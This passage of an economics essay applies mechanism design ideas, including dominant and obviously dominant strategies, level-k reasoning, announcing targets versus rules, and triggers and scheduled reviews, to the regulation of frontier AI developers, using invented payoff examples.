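A law can also fix only part of the text. *Managing Expectations* (Angeletos and Sastry, 2021) mentions a model by Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe in which a central bank knows things about the economy that the public doesn't, but is also tempted to break its promises. In that model, the best arrangement is a cap on inflation that leaves the bank free to act below it. An AI regulator is tempted to drop a rule once developers have complied, so the equivalent would be a minimum strictness that the agency may raise but not lower. Developers could rely on the minimum, though they would still have to predict any increase.

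### Making one choice best whatever rivals do

A developer can't learn from a published rule what its rivals will do. It doesn't need to know if it has a dominant strategy, which is a best response whatever the others choose. Economists call a procedure for collecting private information strategy-proof if telling the truth is a dominant strategy, as *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) explains.

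Suppose five developers can each comply with a rule or cut corners. Without a fine, cutting corners earns a developer more than complying, and the advantage grows as more rivals do it. The table shows one developer's earnings, using invented numbers and assuming a fine that every violator pays.

| Rivals that cut corners | Complying | Cutting corners, no fine | Fine of 10 | Fine of 15 | Fine of 20 |
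|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 36 | 26 | 21 | 16 |
| 1 | 27 | 35 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 24 | 34 | 24 | 19 | 14 |
| 3 | 21 | 33 | 23 | 18 | 13 |
| 4 | 18 | 32 | 22 | 17 | 12 |

With a fine of 10, a developer does better by complying if at most one rival cuts corners, and by cutting corners if three or four do. In a level-k model, developers at every higher level then make the same choice as level-0 developers. With a fine of 15, complying is dominant, so every developer at level 1 or above complies regardless of what level-0 developers do. To set such a fine, the regulator only has to know the largest possible gain from cutting corners, which is 14 here.

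People can still overlook a dominant strategy. With a fine of 15, complying might earn as little as 18 and cutting corners as much as 21. These results never occur in the same situation, but a manager who compares them could wrongly cut corners. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, sets a stricter standard. A strategy is obviously dominant if its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the best possible outcome of any alternative, judged from the point where the two strategies first differ. A fine of 20 meets this standard, because complying earns at least 18 and cutting corners earns at most 16.

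Li's main example is a pair of auctions. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, someone who values the prize at $10 should bid $10. But a bid of $11 might win at a price of $6, while a bid of $10 might win nothing, so the advantage of bidding $10 isn't obvious. If the price instead rises until only one bidder is left, the same person can stay in until it reaches $10, because quitting earlier gains nothing and staying longer can only lead to a loss.

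Li tested the difference on 144 students at Ohio State University, in groups of four. In one pair of games, the players had an order of priority for choosing among four cash prizes. Some groups submitted secret rankings of the prizes, where ranking them honestly is a dominant strategy. Others took turns picking from the remaining prizes, where taking the largest is an obviously dominant strategy. In 36% of the ranking games and 7% of the turn-taking games, the outcome differed from the one that dominant strategies produce. When 404 other students played a single round for up to $15, the figures were 40% and 8%.

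Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models can't explain this gap, because they predict honest rankings from anyone who best responds to some belief about what others will do, however few steps they reason. The students probably had trouble comparing the two choices separately for each thing the others might do. A regulator that relies on dominant strategies therefore also has to make them easy to recognise.

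Fines on real companies rarely meet Li's standard, because a violator may escape them. A developer that cuts corners and escapes the fine earns up to 36, more than it could ever earn by complying, so no fine can make complying obviously dominant. A check before release can, because a developer earns nothing by skipping safety tests if it can't sell a model until an independent auditor has confirmed them.

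If enforcement is weak, complying may not be dominant even in the ordinary sense. Suppose the agency has staff to pursue only two violators. If all five developers cut corners, each has a two-in-five chance of being fined, so a fine of 20 costs it 8 on average, less than the 14 it gains by cutting corners. The fine would have to exceed 35 to keep complying dominant. Alternatively, the agency could hire more people, or at least persuade developers that it would.

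The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine of $10 million a day for violating an order comes to $3.65 billion a year. Congress can't tell whether that is enough without estimating how much a suspended model would have earned and how many customers its developer would lose to rivals during the suspension.

Li also proves that a rule is obviously strategy-proof exactly when an organiser can carry it out with promises that each participant can check for itself. Such a rule would help a developer that can't see how officials treat its rivals, since it wouldn't have to trust them on that point.

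However, a rule that makes compliance the dominant strategy today may not do so over several years. Li notes that dominance often disappears when players can act again after the game ends, or when they play it repeatedly. A developer that complies at low cost may show officials that they could have asked for more, as in Lyon and Maxwell's argument about voluntary restraint. If it expects this to lead to a stricter rule next year, it has a reason to comply late or spend more on complying this year.

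### Announcing the rule or the result

A regulator can tell developers either what rule it will set or what result it will achieve. Central banks face the same choice. In December 2012, the US Federal Reserve tied its low interest rates to a level of unemployment instead of promising low rates until a fixed date. Angeletos and Sastry ask which kind of promise works better when people misjudge how others will respond.

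Their model has two equations. Translated into the terms used here, with Y for the industry's overall safety and D for the average effort of all developers, they are

Y = (1 − α)r + αD

d = (1 − γ) × expected r + γ × expected Y

α is the share of the rule's effect that depends on developers' efforts, rather than on the rule directly. γ measures how much a developer's own effort depends on the overall result, and therefore on what it expects from others. It could be high if customers abandon AI after any company's accident, so that safety work pays off only when the whole industry is safe.

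If everyone forecasts correctly, it makes no difference whether the regulator announces a rule of 60 or promises overall safety of 60, because the rule and overall safety both end up at 60. Angeletos and Sastry show that if each developer hears the announcement but believes that only half of the others did, and that the rest will build nothing, the effect is nearly the same as that of limited depth of reasoning. The table applies their formulas with α = 0.5.

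| Dependence on the overall result | Announcement | Developers' effort | Rule | Overall safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (γ = 0.2) | Rule of 60 | 56.8 | 60 | 58.4 |
| Weak (γ = 0.2) | Safety of 60 | 77.1 | 42.9 | 60 |
| Strong (γ = 0.8) | Rule of 60 | 45.0 | 60 | 52.5 |
| Strong (γ = 0.8) | Safety of 60 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 60 |

When the regulator announces the rule, developers expect others to do too little, so they expect overall safety to be poor and put less into safety. When it announces the level of overall safety instead, they expect the regulator to make up for the others with a stricter rule, so they put in more than they should. This second mistake is smaller when developers care mostly about overall safety, because the regulator has told them what that will be. If the regulator wants both the rule and overall safety to be 60 and considers missing either target equally bad, it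 should announce overall safety when developers care mostly about it and the rule when they care less.

Angeletos and Sastry prove in general that announcing the target is better if and only if the feedback from the overall result is strong enough. This also holds if people overestimate how much others will respond, so a policymaker can use the rule without knowing which mistake people make.

Much of this is hard to apply to AI. In the model, the policymaker keeps its promise, but a regulator can promise a result only if it can tighten the rule when developers fall short. A legislature may need a year to do that, whereas a central bank can change interest rates at its next meeting. There is also no accepted figure for the safety of the AI industry comparable to the unemployment figures that statistical agencies publish every month. Finally, the model has a great many small participants, whereas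 a single large frontier developer can change the overall result and may hold back to see whether others will meet the target.

The result is most useful for deciding what to tell developers when their choices depend strongly on one another. For example, a developer that slows down alone loses its lead. If Congress adopted Amodei's proposal to pace development, developers that look only a few steps ahead might respond better to a promise about the whole industry's pace than to a waiting period alone. The government would need to be able to measure and enforce that pace.

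### Triggers and scheduled reviews

When lawmakers may revise a fixed rule, developers have to forecast the revision. A trigger states in advance what the revision will be and what will cause it. For example, a law could set r = 57.1 and raise it to 71.4 once an official test shows that some model can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. (These are the equilibrium rules when the regulator wants 80 − 0.5d and 100 − 0.5d.) Developers then have to forecast a test result, and they probably understand such tests better than they understand Congress. Two-stage approval likewise ties the regulator's second decision to the results of a trial.

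Current AI laws contain simple triggers. Duties begin when a model's training compute or its developer's revenue passes a set threshold, and a serious incident starts the reporting period.

Developers can anticipate a trigger and try to avoid it. Suppose a stricter rule applies only to models that score 50 or more on a test. Each point of capability earns a developer 2, and the stricter rule costs it 30. A developer whose model could score 60 would give up 22 by stopping at 49, which is less than 30, so it stops. One whose model could score 70 would give up 42, so it accepts the stricter rule. If a developer can make a capable model do badly on the test, it gives up nothing, and the stricter rule may never apply.

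A regulator that thinks one step further would choose a trigger that is hard for a developer to manipulate. Revenue is harder to hold down than a test score, and an outside tester is harder to mislead than a company's own staff. A trigger based on reported incidents rewards companies for not reporting them, unless the penalty for hiding one exceeds the cost of complying with the stricter rule. The regulator could instead tighten the rule for everyone when any company's model passes the test, so that a single developer couldn't prevent the change by holding down its own score. But a developer that already met the stricter standard might set off the trigger to burden its rivals.

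Companies can't manipulate dates in this way, though dates affect when they act. The AI Act gave general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 two more years to comply, so developers had a reason to release a model in July instead of September.

Some reviews are stronger than others. From the start of 2027, California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". The recommendation doesn't change the law, so developers have to predict both the department's advice and the legislature's reaction. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day suspension orders are a stronger form of review, because they lapse unless there is a new finding of danger.

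If a suspension order ends automatically, a developer can be tempted to wait it out. Suppose a 90-day suspension costs the developer 30 and fixing the model costs 40. If the developer expects the order to lapse, it does nothing. If it sees an even chance of renewal each time, waiting costs 60 on average, so it fixes the model. The deadline works only if the developer believes that officials will re-examine the evidence rather than simply let the order lapse.

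Bargaining over a renewal also depends on what happens if Congress doesn't act. June's discussion draft set the same three-year limit on its federal duties and federal preemption. A deadlock would have freed developers from the duties but also brought back state laws. Because each side would have had something to lose, a renewal would have been easier to predict than if only the duties had ended.

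### When a designer tries to use shallow reasoning

In *Level-k Mechanism Design*, de Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2016) prove that, under fairly general conditions, a regulator cannot use developers' limited depth of reasoning, and the misjudgments of rivals it causes, to get them to reveal information against their own interests.

The regulator in the earlier example wants r = 80 from developers with low safety costs and r = 50 from those with high safety costs, but it can't observe the costs. A low-cost developer saves 15 by passing as a high-cost one. The regulator's plan therefore violates the standard requirement, called an incentive constraint, that nobody should gain by acting as if their private information were different when everyone else is honest.

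Suppose a procedure, with any number of reports, bids or hearings, carries out the plan for developers at levels 1 and 2. A low-cost developer at level 2 believes its rivals are at level 1. The procedure works against level-1 rivals, so the developer expects a rule of 80. If it copied a high-cost developer at level 2, it would expect a rule of 50. It prefers 50, so it copies, and the procedure fails. This is a failure even if the developer is wrong about its rivals, because the procedure was supposed to give the same result against rivals at either level.

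The regulator therefore has to make honesty worthwhile, as it would with perfectly rational developers. It could offer faster approval, worth slightly more than 15, to any developer that accepts the strict rule. High-cost developers wouldn't take the offer if the extra 30 points cost them more than the faster approval is worth. De Clippel and colleagues show that the result also holds for cognitive hierarchy models and doesn't depend on where the players' reasoning starts. However, in *Continuous level-k mechanism design*, de Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2023) find that limited depth does help in one way, because a design for level-k players can withstand small errors in the designer's model almost automatically, while achieving this in equilibrium is very demanding.

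The impossibility applies when the designer wants one specific outcome for each set of facts. *Mechanism design with level-k types* (Kneeland, 2017) studies a designer that will accept any of several outcomes. In one example, a seller's cost is 2 or 6, a buyer's value is 3 or 7, and the designer wants them to trade whenever the buyer's value is higher, at any price. In equilibrium, no procedure achieves this without a subsidy. When the low-cost seller meets the high-value buyer, the seller will be honest only if the price is at least 5, and the buyer only if it is at most 4. With level-k players, the designer can always achieve this trade without a subsidy, because the price can vary with how far each side reasons. A regulator might have similar freedom if it wanted two developers to share a safety test and didn't care what one paid the other.

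A designer who knows how far ahead people reason can do more. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) studies buyers and sellers whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Both name a price, and they trade halfway between the two if the buyer's is at least as high. In equilibrium, their average combined gain is about 0.14. If both are at level 2, each expects the other to bargain harder than they do, and so names a more generous price. They then trade more often and gain about 0.15, so a designer who knew this would not correct their mistake.

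Crawford finds that when the designer doesn't know the parties' levels and requires honesty to be a best response at every level, the best direct procedure is nearly always a posted price, which each side can only accept or refuse. Honesty is then each side's best choice whatever the other does, so it doesn't matter how many steps ahead they look. In this example, a price of 0.5 produces an average gain of 0.125, about 11% less than in equilibrium. The regulatory equivalent would be a standard package of duties and benefits that a developer can accept or refuse. It would ignore many differences between companies, but officials wouldn't have to estimate how many steps ahead each one looks.

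De Clippel and colleagues object to treating people differently according to their depth of reasoning, because depth doesn't change what people want, and a designer who misjudges it may do worse than with an ordinary rule. In AI regulation, newcomers probably reason the fewest steps ahead, so they would be the easiest to exploit. A law firm could end the regulator's advantage by explaining the procedure to them.
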